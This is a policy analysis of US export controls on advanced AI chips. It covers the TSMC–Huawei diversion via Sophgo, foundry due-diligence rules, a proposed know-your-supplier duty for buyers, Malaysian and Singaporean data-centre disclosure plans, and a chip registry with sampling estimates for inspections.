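US rules have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found that TSMC had made its main chiplet, one of several pieces of silicon that make up the processor. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and reportedly stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered a matching chip.

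The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that TSMC had made nearly three million of these chiplets for Sophgo. According to the Committee, Sophgo ordered them as its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. Huawei said in 2024 that TSMC had made no chips for it since the 2020 restrictions, and TSMC said it had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

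Early estimates of the quantity were lower. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers, the silicon discs on which a foundry makes many chips at once, through Sophgo and other Chinese designers. They considered this a small amount next to the tens of thousands of wafers that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had produced for Huawei. But if the Committee's figure of three million chiplets is right, TSMC's contribution was not small, because that many chiplets would take 20,000 to 37,500 wafers at an assumed yield of 80 to 150 per wafer.

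The Committee also cites a US estimate that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Even if each processor needed two chiplets, three million chiplets would be enough for 1.5 million processors. Huawei may not be able to use them all, because each processor also needs fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and China produces almost none.

The Committee reports that TSMC has faced a potential penalty of $1 billion, but does not report a final one. The maximum civil penalty is twice the transaction's value, so $1 billion at that maximum would correspond to about $500 million of sales. Patel and colleagues blame TSMC for weak checks on its customers. The Committee says a customer misled TSMC, but being misled is no defence against a civil penalty. TSMC has since cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. It also faces a dispute over how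 to classify the S60, an AI chip from the Chinese designer Enflame, which is a separate issue from hiding a customer.

### The presumption that a chip is an AI chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules for foundries in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. That month it also added 16 companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

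Before the rule, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. Foundries depended heavily on what customers told them, because contracts could forbid them from analysing the design files and a chip's performance is hard to judge from those files.

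The new rule starts from the opposite assumption:

1. The foundry looks at how it makes the chip. If it uses the "16/14 nanometre" generation of technology or anything newer, BIS presumes that a logic chip, meaning one that processes data, is a controlled AI chip for data centres.
2. The presumption falls away if the designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that meets the conditions to count as "authorised".
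3. For other designers, the foundry can rebut the presumption if it packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed places, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
4. A packaging company on a BIS list can give the same attestation.
5. If none of these applies, the foundry or packager has to treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and get a licence wherever one is necessary.

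For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion.

### How a packaging company checks the count

Nobody has to count individual transistors. BIS uses an approximation for each piece of silicon:

*transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × area in square millimetres*

The foundry knows both figures without opening the design file. Suppose its process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. A 300-square-millimetre chip then counts as having 27 billion transistors, which is below the limit. If a packaging company puts two of these chips into one processor, the total is 54 billion and the attestation is no longer available. The designer cannot lower the count by claiming that part of the chip is empty, because the formula uses the number of transistors the process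 could fit in that area.

Packaging companies matter because they see the final combination of chips, which the foundry may not. Those that work for outside customers are called OSATs, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. The BIS list started with 24 companies that package or test chips, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. None of the 24 had its head office in China.

If these rules had applied to Sophgo's order, the company would have had to get a licence or show a final product below the limit to an approved packager or TSMC's own packaging operation. The chiplets could still have gone into Huawei processors later if they had left the foundry inside a less powerful product, but that would have been far more awkward than ordering them directly.

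### Approved and authorised designers

BIS and other agencies vet approved designers individually, considering each company's record on export controls, any doubts about its ownership, and its history of buying advanced chips. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. A company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country cannot qualify.

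Authorised designers do not need individual approval from BIS in advance. They must have their head office in Taiwan or a country in BIS's Country Groups A:1 or A:5, mostly US allies, and no ultimate parent in an excluded country. They also have to give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes to BIS every quarter. Each report contains:

- the designer's name, address and contact person
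- a completed customer-vetting form
- the products, with model numbers if known, and the quantities sold

The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party is on a US restricted list, and general warning signs such as a customer who seems to be overpaying. An answer that raises a concern counts as a red flag.

BIS learns from these reports about designers it has not yet vetted, but they can arrive months after a sale. A sale on 1 February, for instance, need not be reported until 31 May, a month after the quarter ends. The reports also list how many chips the designer bought but not who received them afterwards. To notice an order like Sophgo's, BIS or the foundry would have to compare that quantity with the designer's own sales and ask where the rest had gone.

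The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant chip designers' authorised status to be temporary. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer that applies can count as authorised for only 180 days, so a company that applies on the last day could lose the status at the end of June 2027 if BIS has not approved it by then.

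### What changed in November 2026

The Committee's report criticised the transistor attestations. It argued that a Chinese designer could stay just below the transistor limit, leave out HBM and still get a chip that exceeded US performance limits. The Committee wanted BIS to abolish these exceptions and vet designers faster.

The November rule covers part of this. According to National Law Review, foundries and packagers can no longer use the transistor attestations if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or another country in three BIS groups of higher-risk destinations. The same now applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The foundry has to check the locations of the designer and its parent separately. For example, it can't use the attestations for a designer in Singapore, even if the parent is British.

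The table shows what happens to a chip with 25 billion transistors:

| Designer | Under the January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, an approved designer | Presumption does not hold | No change |
| German company with German owners | Can be authorised, or rely on an attestation | No change, but must apply for approval by 31 December to keep authorised status without a break |
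| Singaporean company with local owners | Can rely on an attestation | Needs BIS approval, or the foundry needs a licence |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | Can rely on an attestation | Cannot get approval, so the foundry needs a licence |
| German company secretly working for a Chinese one that owns no part of it | Looks like any other German company | Looks like any other German company |

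A second change affects designers of chips that really are powerful enough to fall under the controls. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, a foundry or packager now needs a licence to send such a chip anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers cannot be authorised, because Israel is outside the eligible country groups, and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. None of the 33 companies on the first approved list has its head office in Israel. TSMC could therefore need a licence to send an Israeli start-up an AI chip that the start-up designed, even if nobody suspects the start-up of working for China.

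Korean suppliers may lose business too. Small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the attestations, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are Korean. The article describes the change as an attempt to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs to stay below the transistor limit.

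### Why foundries are easier to check than resellers

Only a few foundries can make chips this advanced, so BIS can use them to get information about many more designers. A foundry knows how it made a chip, how large the chip is and how many it delivered, while a reseller may know only what its supplier and customer say about a server.

Custom chips also carry evidence of their origin, because a foundry makes a separate set of patterned plates, called masks, for each design. A chiplet with a unique design can therefore point to a single order. An H100 found in Shanghai does not identify its buyer, because thousands of companies may have bought identical chips. The trail from Huawei's processor led to Sophgo through a unique chiplet design, but only after TSMC had made the chiplets and somebody had taken a processor apart. Regular teardowns of new Chinese processors could reveal such orders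 sooner, but they cannot prevent the first shipment.

The Committee complains that the controls depend heavily on foreign foundries to work out who is ordering a chip and who will receive it. Ownership checks at a foundry, like those elsewhere, can miss a client that controls a company without owning shares in it. For example, a front company with real engineers and a Japanese or German address could pass the vetting form if its Chinese client paid it through a design contract. Records of the client's payments and engineering instructions would be better evidence, but the quarterly reports do not include them.

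Transistor counts are also only a rough proxy for performance. Designers outside the listed countries can still use the attestations, so a hidden client could still exploit the gap the Committee described by using a front company outside those countries. Because the limit applies to each package, a buyer might also connect many smaller chips on a circuit board. That would be less efficient than using one large processor, but a company with no access to better chips might accept the inefficiency.

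### Objections from industry

*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, says the January 2025 rule placed the heaviest compliance burden on foundries, which have to collect information from designers and packagers, verify it and report to BIS. The rule also affected more chips than the industry had expected. A chip meant for something other than AI can fall under the presumption because of how the foundry makes it, and BIS could refuse its export without an acceptable attestation.

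CSIS was more optimistic than the Committee, and thought the rule greatly reduced the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips. But CSIS also advised Chinese designers to move their packaging to approved companies outside China, which could then attest to the transistor counts. This was sensible advice for an honest designer, but the Committee wanted to close that route because the attestation shows how many transistors a chip has without identifying who wants it.

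Foundries may respond by refusing more business than the law requires. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders to be packaged at Chinese sites, even sites run by an approved company. Losing some small customers may be cheaper for TSMC than risking another $1 billion penalty, but a small designer that loses its foundry has few alternatives.

CSIS also doubted that BIS had enough capacity to enforce the rule. When BIS published the rule in 2025, it expected only 375 more licence applications a year, but that estimate predates the November changes. BIS said it extended the approval deadline in April 2026 to give designers more time to apply and because it needed more time to process applications. Decisions on those applications matter more under the November rule, since approval is now the main way for many honest designers to avoid needing a licence. The rule already applies, although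 companies can comment on the changes until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

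## What could a know-your-supplier duty require of buyers and data centres?

Sellers and foundries have to find out who their customers are. US export rules do not generally require buyers to find out how their suppliers got the chips, although the rules do punish buyers who know the chips have an illegal history. A know-your-supplier duty would make large buyers look into that history before they pay.

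### General Prohibition 10

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR covers almost anything a company could do with illegally exported goods. BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability* lists buying, financing, storing, using, transporting and servicing among the forbidden acts, if the company knows that a violation involving the item has occurred or is about to occur. No licence exception applies. In a separate section on violations, BIS also forbids negotiating such a deal, so a broker can break the law without owning the chips.

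The ban can affect a buyer who learns of a violation only after the purchase. Suppose a data centre buys servers in good faith and learns six months later that a previous owner smuggled them out of the United States. The purchase was lawful because the buyer didn't know about the smuggling, but the ban also covers use, so the data centre would need authorisation from BIS to keep running the servers. A repair company that knew about the smuggling could not service them. This is one reason Morrison Foerster warn that enforcement risk now extends to data-centre operators, forwarders and banks.

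The weak point is the word "knowledge", which for buyers, as for sellers, includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a stranger offers H100s at an ordinary price with ordinary-looking papers, a buyer who asks no further questions may never learn enough to have "knowledge".

### The Ascend guidance

In May 2025 BIS largely removed that excuse for one group of chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers powerful AI chips from companies with a head office or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, and names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS presumes that these chips involve a violation, because their designers probably used US software or their factories used equipment based on US technology. At least one of these steps would then probably have needed a licence:

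1. The Chinese designer sends its production files to the factory.
2. The factory sends the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller.
3. A company under certain Entity List restrictions takes part in the deal.

BIS tells anyone who wants to buy or use such a chip to first confirm with the supplier that the transfers in the first two steps were authorised. It exempts people who obtain a chip only to analyse it, for example by taking it apart.

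The BIS guidance on Chinese AI chips is probably the closest thing in current US rules to a know-your-supplier duty for AI chips. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI Diffusion Rule* concludes that chip buyers will need to vet their supply chains. Lichtenbaum (2025) writes in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that BIS notified everyone, in the United States and abroad, that the chips probably have an unlawful origin. After that public warning, a buyer can hardly deny being aware of a high probability that the chips' origin is unlawful.

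A chip's origin can matter more than its name. Huawei's Ascend 910 and 910B have similar names but very different legal positions. Huawei bought the original 910 lawfully from TSMC in 2019 and 2020, so companies can still use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*.

The guidance works much like a ban, because few sellers of an Ascend 910C could prove that BIS authorised its production. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes it as effectively requiring a licence for any use. The same approach would not work for Nvidia's chips. Most H100s outside China are presumably there lawfully, so treating them as illegal by default would mainly punish honest owners. Buyers need a way to identify the few that were smuggled, and other industries have tried several methods.

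### Electronic parts for the US military

US defence contractors have to control where they buy electronics, mainly to keep out counterfeits. *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), a standard clause in defence contracts, defines an authorised supplier as one with a contract or written permission from the original manufacturer to sell the part. According to the National Law Review, if a part is in production or in stock, contractors have to buy it from the manufacturer, an authorised supplier, or a supplier that gets its parts only from those two. They can use a supplier they have approved themselves only if none of these has the part.

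The clause also requires contractors to be able to trace parts back to the original manufacturer. If they can't, they must inspect and test the parts. According to FindLaw's *Sources of Electronic Parts*, subcontractors have the same duties unless they are the original manufacturer. In a 2018 notice on GovInfo, the US Defense Department gave itself the power to audit and reject a contractor's supplier if there is credible evidence that the supplier has delivered counterfeits.

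An "authorised" label can mislead buyers about where a product came from. When the Defense Department proposed the rules in 2015, it pointed out that an authorised reseller need not get its parts from the original manufacturer. Similarly, a reseller of AI servers could have a genuine partnership with Nvidia and still sell machines it got elsewhere.

The National Law Review criticised the rules as close to strict liability, because contractors nearly have to guarantee the whole supply chain. There is little evidence of what the rules have achieved. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found weaknesses in how the department and its contractors reported suspected counterfeits, which made the reports less useful as an early warning. That audit covered reporting and came before the sourcing rules were final, so it does not show whether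 fewer counterfeits now get through.

Defence buyers can make up for missing papers by testing a part, because a counterfeit often fails the test. Testing does not reveal smuggling, because a smuggled H100 is genuine and will pass. A buyer of AI chips therefore has no substitute for a missing sales history.

### Prescription drugs

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 comes closer to what a chip buyer would need, because it follows individual packages. Manufacturers put a serial number on each package of most prescription medicines, and companies may trade only with authorised partners, generally those with the right licence or registration. A company that suspects a package has to set it aside and investigate. It can send the serial number to the manufacturer, which normally has 24 hours to confirm whether the number is its own. If the product is illegitimate, the company has to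 notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 hours of finding out.

At first, sellers also had to give buyers a history of every earlier sale, going back to the manufacturer. The law ended that requirement in November 2023 and moved to electronic records. Each company now keeps its own records, and investigators combine them when needed. Competitors don't have to trust each other as much under this system, but buyers no longer automatically see the whole chain.

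Congress allowed ten years for the full system, and the FDA later gave small pharmacies until November 2026 to meet the final requirements. In 2022 the drug maker Gilead alleged in a civil lawsuit that a network of distributors had sold more than 85,000 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines, worth over $250 million, with forged sales histories. If the allegations are right, the system failed seriously, because buyers received the documents the law required and still bought counterfeits. Gilead could tell that the histories were false because it knew which distributors it had sold to, so a buyer who asked Gilead about the first sale might have found out too.

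### Conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which have helped to finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to make a reasonable inquiry into where the minerals in their products came from. If the minerals may have come from that region, the companies have to investigate the chain of custody and publish a report, but they do not have to stop buying.

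GAO estimated that 67% of the companies that filed reports for 2013, the first year, could not determine where their minerals came from. In later years more companies could, often with the help of smelter audits. Every mineral has to pass through a smelter, and there are far fewer smelters than mines or manufacturers. But in 2024 GAO found that the rule had not reduced violence in the region.

Chips would be easier for buyers to trace than minerals in some ways. A server keeps its serial number, while ore from different mines is mixed together in a furnace. There are also only a few large server builders, and they could play the role that smelters play in mineral supply chains. The disappointing results of mineral disclosure rules are still relevant, because a duty that only requires disclosure lets a company report that it does not know where a product came from and buy it anyway.

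### What the duty could contain

No government has adopted a general know-your-supplier duty for AI chips. The version in this table is assembled from the precedents, although researchers have proposed some of its elements for other purposes.

| Element | What a buyer would do | Precedent | Related proposals for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Carry out the checks once its purchases over 12 months exceed 12,000,000 TPP, or 758 H100s | BIS's November 2026 threshold for rented compute | None specific to purchases |
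| Earlier sales | Get proof of every sale and delivery back to the server builder | Drug sales histories until 2023; defence traceability | Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of exported chips |
| Serial numbers | Ask the chip designer or server builder to confirm each number and the first sale | Drug manufacturers' replies to buyers | Avellar and Grunewald propose checking serial numbers during inspections |
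| Seller | Identify its owners and check whether it is authorised to sell the chips | Authorised suppliers and trading partners | C4ADS calls for stronger verification requirements for intermediaries |
| Records | Keep the evidence for five years, with a log of machines arriving and leaving | EAR record-keeping period; logs under the abolished Data Center Validated End User scheme | Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require inventory records |
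| Gaps | Hold or refuse the goods, and report signs of a violation | Drug buyers' duties to set aside and report | BIS's Ascend guidance asks for confirmation before a purchase |

Applying the threshold to a 12-month total makes it harder to avoid by splitting an order. Greg Lui's alleged order of 27 servers contained 216 H100s. That would be below the threshold, but four such orders in a year would exceed it. The total would have to include purchases by companies under the same owner, because otherwise a buyer could avoid the threshold by setting up another company.

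The duty's most useful feature may be that it also covers resellers, since they are buyers too. A reseller that handled more than 758 H100s a year would need a file on each machine's earlier sales before buying it. The reseller could pass the file on with the hardware, so the next buyer would not have to compile that history from scratch.

The serial-number check depends on companies such as Nvidia and server builders, which have no general duty to answer a stranger's question and might refuse to reveal their customers. A limited reply would usually be enough. It could confirm that the number is genuine, name the country of first delivery, and state whether anyone has reported the machine stolen or diverted. A central registry could provide this information automatically.

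### A broker with 2,000 used H100s

Suppose a broker in Singapore offers a data centre in Frankfurt 2,000 used H100s in 250 servers. The broker says a Malaysian cloud company bought the servers new in early 2024 and is now replacing them. At an assumed $15,000 per chip, the price is $30 million. The chips total about 31.7 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold.

The broker sends a spreadsheet of serial numbers, photographs of the labels, a copy of the first invoice and a signed promise that the chips have never been to China. All of this comes from the party with the strongest interest in the sale. The data centre would need better evidence:

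| Question | Not enough | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who bought the servers first? | Copy of an invoice from the broker | The server builder confirms all 250 serial numbers and the sale to the Malaysian company |
| Did that company sell them to the broker? | Letter on its letterhead | The company confirms the sale through contacts that the buyer found itself, and the payment and delivery records match |
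| Did they enter and leave Malaysia lawfully? | Broker's written promise | A licence, or proof of why none was necessary at the time; confirmation from the Malaysian authorities for the export |
| Who used them? | "General cloud services" | Records of the largest customers and their ultimate parents, or an independent auditor's summary |
| Who is the broker? | Website and business card | Company-register extract, owners' names and a bank account in its own name |
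| Are these the same machines? | Photographs of labels | Inspection before payment, with serial numbers read from the running hardware |

For the last row, an engineer might open 30 of the 250 servers, chosen at random. If 25 servers were not the ones on the list, the engineer would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. If only five were wrong, the chance would be slightly under half. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a largely false shipment, but it can easily miss a few smuggled machines. Comparing all 250 numbers with the server builder's records would help find those few, and should cost much less than opening every machine.

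Buyers have reason to ask who used the hardware even when its paper trail is complete, because BIS now reads its October 2023 controls as already covering some data centres that mainly served Chinese companies. National Law Review calls this position retroactive. If a Chinese customer used most of the Malaysian company's computing power from the start, and the seller knew it, the original export may have been illegal on BIS's reading. General Prohibition 10 could then apply to a German buyer who knows this. The reading is disputed, so a cautious buyer would ask BIS before paying.

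Malaysia has its own requirement for exporting the chips. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), a statement from the country's trade ministry, made all such exports subject to a permit from July 2025. But the legal provision behind it requires 30 days' notice from an exporter who knows or reasonably suspects that the goods will reach someone who should not have them. An exporter with no such knowledge or suspicion might therefore argue that it needed no permit, so the Frankfurt buyer should ask the ministry whether one is required.

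If everything matches, the data centre can buy the servers. If the Malaysian company confirms 210 servers but has no record of the other 40, the data centre could buy the 210 and refuse the rest until somebody explains the gap. It would be much more worrying if the server builder replied that it had sold the machines to a small company in Texas for use in the United States, which is what Lenovo's first sale to Hao Global looked like. In that case, the data centre should stop the purchase, keep the correspondence and report the offer.

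Most resales in Malaysia now need a licence from BIS, which would help a buyer there with its checks. Holland & Knight report a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Resales in Frankfurt would not normally need such a licence, so the buyer's own checks would matter more there.

### Disclosure by data centres in Malaysia

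Governments can also collect some of this information themselves. On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country would pass a law requiring data centres to report their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know where each site is and which operators and large cloud companies are involved. It has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating. Companies applying to build a data centre would have to give similar details, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

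In Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), Johari describes people who rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. A landlord that only rents out space may have no record of what its tenants bring in. A know-your-supplier duty could require data centres to log machines entering and leaving the building, even when they do not own the hardware. Such a log would have recorded these GPUs leaving.

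Data centres will only have to declare GPUs that are subject to US export controls, according to Johari's reply to The Star in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). This makes the plan narrower than it first sounded. The Digital Ministry expects to present the bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Johari's ministry does not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, finds this understandable, because operators never had to disclose their customers before and most have promised them confidentiality. He wants a secure reporting system that protects commercial information.

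The number of imported GPUs would be a good starting point for an inspector, but power use is a poor way to confirm that the chips are still on site, for the same reasons as in the Megaspeed comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Johari did not say whether data centres would report models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. If data centres did not report serial numbers, an operator could re-export new chips and show an inspector the same number of older ones.

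Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. The charge is meant to stop operators from booking power years ahead, but it could also raise the cost of keeping a nearly empty site as cover for smuggling. It would hardly discourage a smuggler who expects a large profit from each shipment.

It is unclear what Malaysia could do with evidence of re-exports. The Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, points to existing controls under the Strategic Trade Act and the permit requirement. But Johari said his colleagues were still studying whether current law could be used against re-exports of US-controlled chips. He also said on 12 November that he could not see which law would allow an investigation of Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix if it had bought GPUs for its own data centres. By late November, his ministry was working with other agencies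 to check the company.

### Singapore's approach

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore already knows "exactly how [AI chips] are deployed within data centres in Singapore itself", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He offered to help US officials carry out checks, as Singapore did in June 2025 when BIS visited Megaspeed to verify goods and documents. The government has not published its tracking data, so outsiders cannot test his claim.

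Even perfect records of Singapore's data centres would cover only a small part of the trade. Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics that the newspaper cites. Most of the rest went straight to other countries. A week later, Wong acknowledged that Singapore does not have full information on where such chips end up, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore and the United States are working on a way to share information. Wong said that when Singapore had asked for some, "not all of it was forthcoming".

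The US rule is pushing buyers towards some of the same checks. In The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a customs specialist at PwC Singapore says that suppliers now need detailed information from buyers about where products go next and who will use them. Some shipments have stalled while companies collect this information. The Chinese version, The Business Times' *出口管制收紧为新加坡带来的机遇* (2026), adds that many companies based in Singapore lack the knowledge and tools to keep up. PwC sells help with compliance, so it has a commercial interest in this subject. However, the article also reports that of ten companies that BIS penalised in 2026, at least four had a dedicated trade-compliance team, which did not prevent the penalties.

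### How well would the duty work?

A know-your-supplier duty would do little to stop a buyer who is part of the scheme. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly bought its servers directly from the manufacturer. Its supplier was genuine, and every serial number would have matched. The alleged crime happened after delivery. The customers in China at the end of a smuggling route would not comply either, and the United States has little power over them. Much of the known smuggling involves buyers like these, so the duty could not replace checks by sellers.

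Forgery is a smaller problem if the buyer contacts each earlier owner and the server builder independently. But an earlier owner can still mislead the buyer. If the Malaysian company in the example were a front, it could truthfully confirm that it sold the 250 servers and say nothing about another 250 it sent to China.

The checks add proportionally more to the cost of a small purchase. Suppose the Frankfurt checks take 400 hours of work at $150 an hour, or $60,000. That is 0.2% of a $30 million order but 25% of a $240,000 order for 16 chips, so the duty needs a threshold. Smugglers can exploit the threshold by keeping shipments small. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in customs data averaged about $270,000, and most would probably involve too few chips to trigger the duty unless one buyer received many of them.

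The second-hand market would suffer most at first. Owners who bought chips before the duty took effect may have lost their papers or bought from a company that has since closed. Careful buyers would pay less for their chips. This could help smugglers, who could buy the undocumented chips cheaply and sell them in China, where customers don't ask for a sales history. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the full duty only to chips first sold after a certain date and asking for whatever evidence still exists for older ones. Over time, owners would have a reason to keep their records, because fully documented chips would sell for more.

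A know-your-supplier duty would help investigators mainly by giving them a second set of records. Gigabyte could trace the rack found in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer, but no further. If that customer had sold the rack to an honest dealer, who then sold it to a smuggler, the dealer's file would list the Malaysian company as the supplier, and its sales records would list the next buyer. Investigators could start by questioning the dealer instead of Gigabyte's customer, which might deny everything.

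## Could a chip registry, location checks or outside auditors restore the trail?

Even if every buyer kept a file on its suppliers, investigators would have to collect the files one company at a time. A chip registry would hold the same facts in a single database, where BIS could look up a serial number and see which company is supposed to have the chip. Someone would then have to check that the company has it, by visiting, asking for the chip back or measuring how quickly the chip responds to a signal.

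### What a registry would record

Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023), in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, proposed that sellers register every sale of a controlled chip with BIS, under a unique number that the manufacturer assigns. Sellers would also report second-hand sales and chips that somebody had lost or destroyed. A fuller version might work like this:

| Event | New entry | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
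| Manufacture | Chip's number and model | Chip designer |
| Assembly | Which modules went into which server | Server builder |
| Sale or export | Seller, buyer, delivery address, date, and the licence or the reason none was necessary | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer |
| Installation | Data centre and rack | Operator |
| Repair | Number of the old module and its replacement | Repair company |
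| Loss, theft or scrapping | Date and evidence | Current holder |

The assembly and repair entries would let BIS keep track of modules that leave their original server.

BIS would need to read the whole registry. An outside auditor could see the entries for the site it is visiting, and a possible buyer could check one serial number and get a short answer. Competitors should not have access, because the full database would reveal the customers of Nvidia and each of its rivals. That information would also make it a tempting target for hackers.

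At present, a seller is generally liable for a later diversion only if it knew about it in advance. The biggest legal change a registry could allow would be to require the last recorded holder of a chip to produce it on request or show who received it. Failure to do so would not prove smuggling, since the chip might have been stolen, but investigators would know which company to question first.

### When a reseller does not report

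Suppose Rimba Compute, the hypothetical Malaysian cloud company, sells ten of its 100 servers to a reseller in Penang, which sends them to China and reports nothing. The registry still lists those servers' 80 chips at Rimba, and nobody will notice the error until somebody checks.

When an inspector asks for the chips, Rimba has to explain where they went. The inspector can move on to the reseller if Rimba has a contract, a payment record and a delivery receipt, but Rimba is in trouble itself if it has none of these. A careful seller would therefore refuse to hand over servers until the buyer had confirmed the transfer in the registry. That refusal would do more to get foreign resellers to report than a US fine they might never pay.

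In Malaysia and the other four countries on the November 2026 list, most resales need a licence anyway, so BIS could make registration a condition of getting one. Elsewhere, registration would depend on cooperation from foreign companies and governments. Avellar and Grunewald would like a registry to cover re-exports from third countries but warn that this cooperation may not be feasible everywhere.

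A harder problem arises when the last recorded holder has little to lose. If Hao Global, the Houston shell company, had correctly registered its purchases from Lenovo, investigators would have identified it quickly, but it would have had hardly any assets to forfeit.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Nobody can visit millions of chips, but a random sample can reveal whether a significant share is missing. Let *f* be the share of registered chips that somebody has diverted, and *n* the number that inspectors check. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is where it should be is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *n* of them are is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

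*chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

For a 90% chance, (1 − *f*)ⁿ has to fall to 0.1, which gives *n* = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − *f*). When *f* is small, *n* is roughly 2.3 ÷ *f*.

| Share of chips diverted | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0.046% | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 |

The size of the fleet hardly affects these numbers, as long as it is much larger than the sample. What matters is the share.

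Schneider and colleagues estimated that with 5,000 inspections a year, BIS could be more than 90% confident that nobody was smuggling the thousands of chips needed for a supercomputer. By the formula, 5,000 checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip when about one in 2,170 is missing, or 1,000 in a fleet of 2.2 million and 5,000 in a fleet of 11 million. Both fleet sizes are consistent with their description of a market where companies sell millions of controlled chips a year.

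The fleet has grown since 2023, and Nvidia now counts tens of millions of GPUs in approved countries. If 20 million of them were in the registry and 5,000 had gone to China, BIS would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of the 5,000 with 5,000 checks, and a 90% chance with about 9,200. Some of the GPUs Nvidia counts are presumably in the United States or too weak to need tracking, so the registry may be smaller than that.

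Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI estimates would be much easier to detect. If 3% of registered chips were missing, 76 checks would probably be enough to find one, and 5,000 would find about 150. The larger sample would also very likely give an estimate within half a percentage point of the true share. No existing estimate of smuggling is based on this kind of measurement.

If 50,000 of the 136,000 GPUs Megaspeed imported were really missing, a request to produce five of them, chosen at random by serial number, would have had about a 90% chance of including a missing one. To choose them, BIS would have needed a complete list of the serial numbers that suppliers had shipped to the company, which a registry would provide.

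All these figures depend on assumptions that may fail in practice:

- **The registry is complete.** A sample of registered chips can't include one that nobody registered.
- **Every check works.** If inspectors recognise a missing chip only half the time, perhaps because a replica fools them, they need about twice as many checks: 460 instead of 230 for a 1% share.
- **The holder gets little warning.** With enough notice, a company could borrow chips from another site.
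- **Inspectors choose chips individually.** Suppose that there are 100 data centres of equal size and one of them has diverted everything. Checking 230 chips from across the whole fleet has a 90% chance of exposing it. Visiting ten data centres and checking 23 chips in each has only a 10% chance, although the number of chips is the same.

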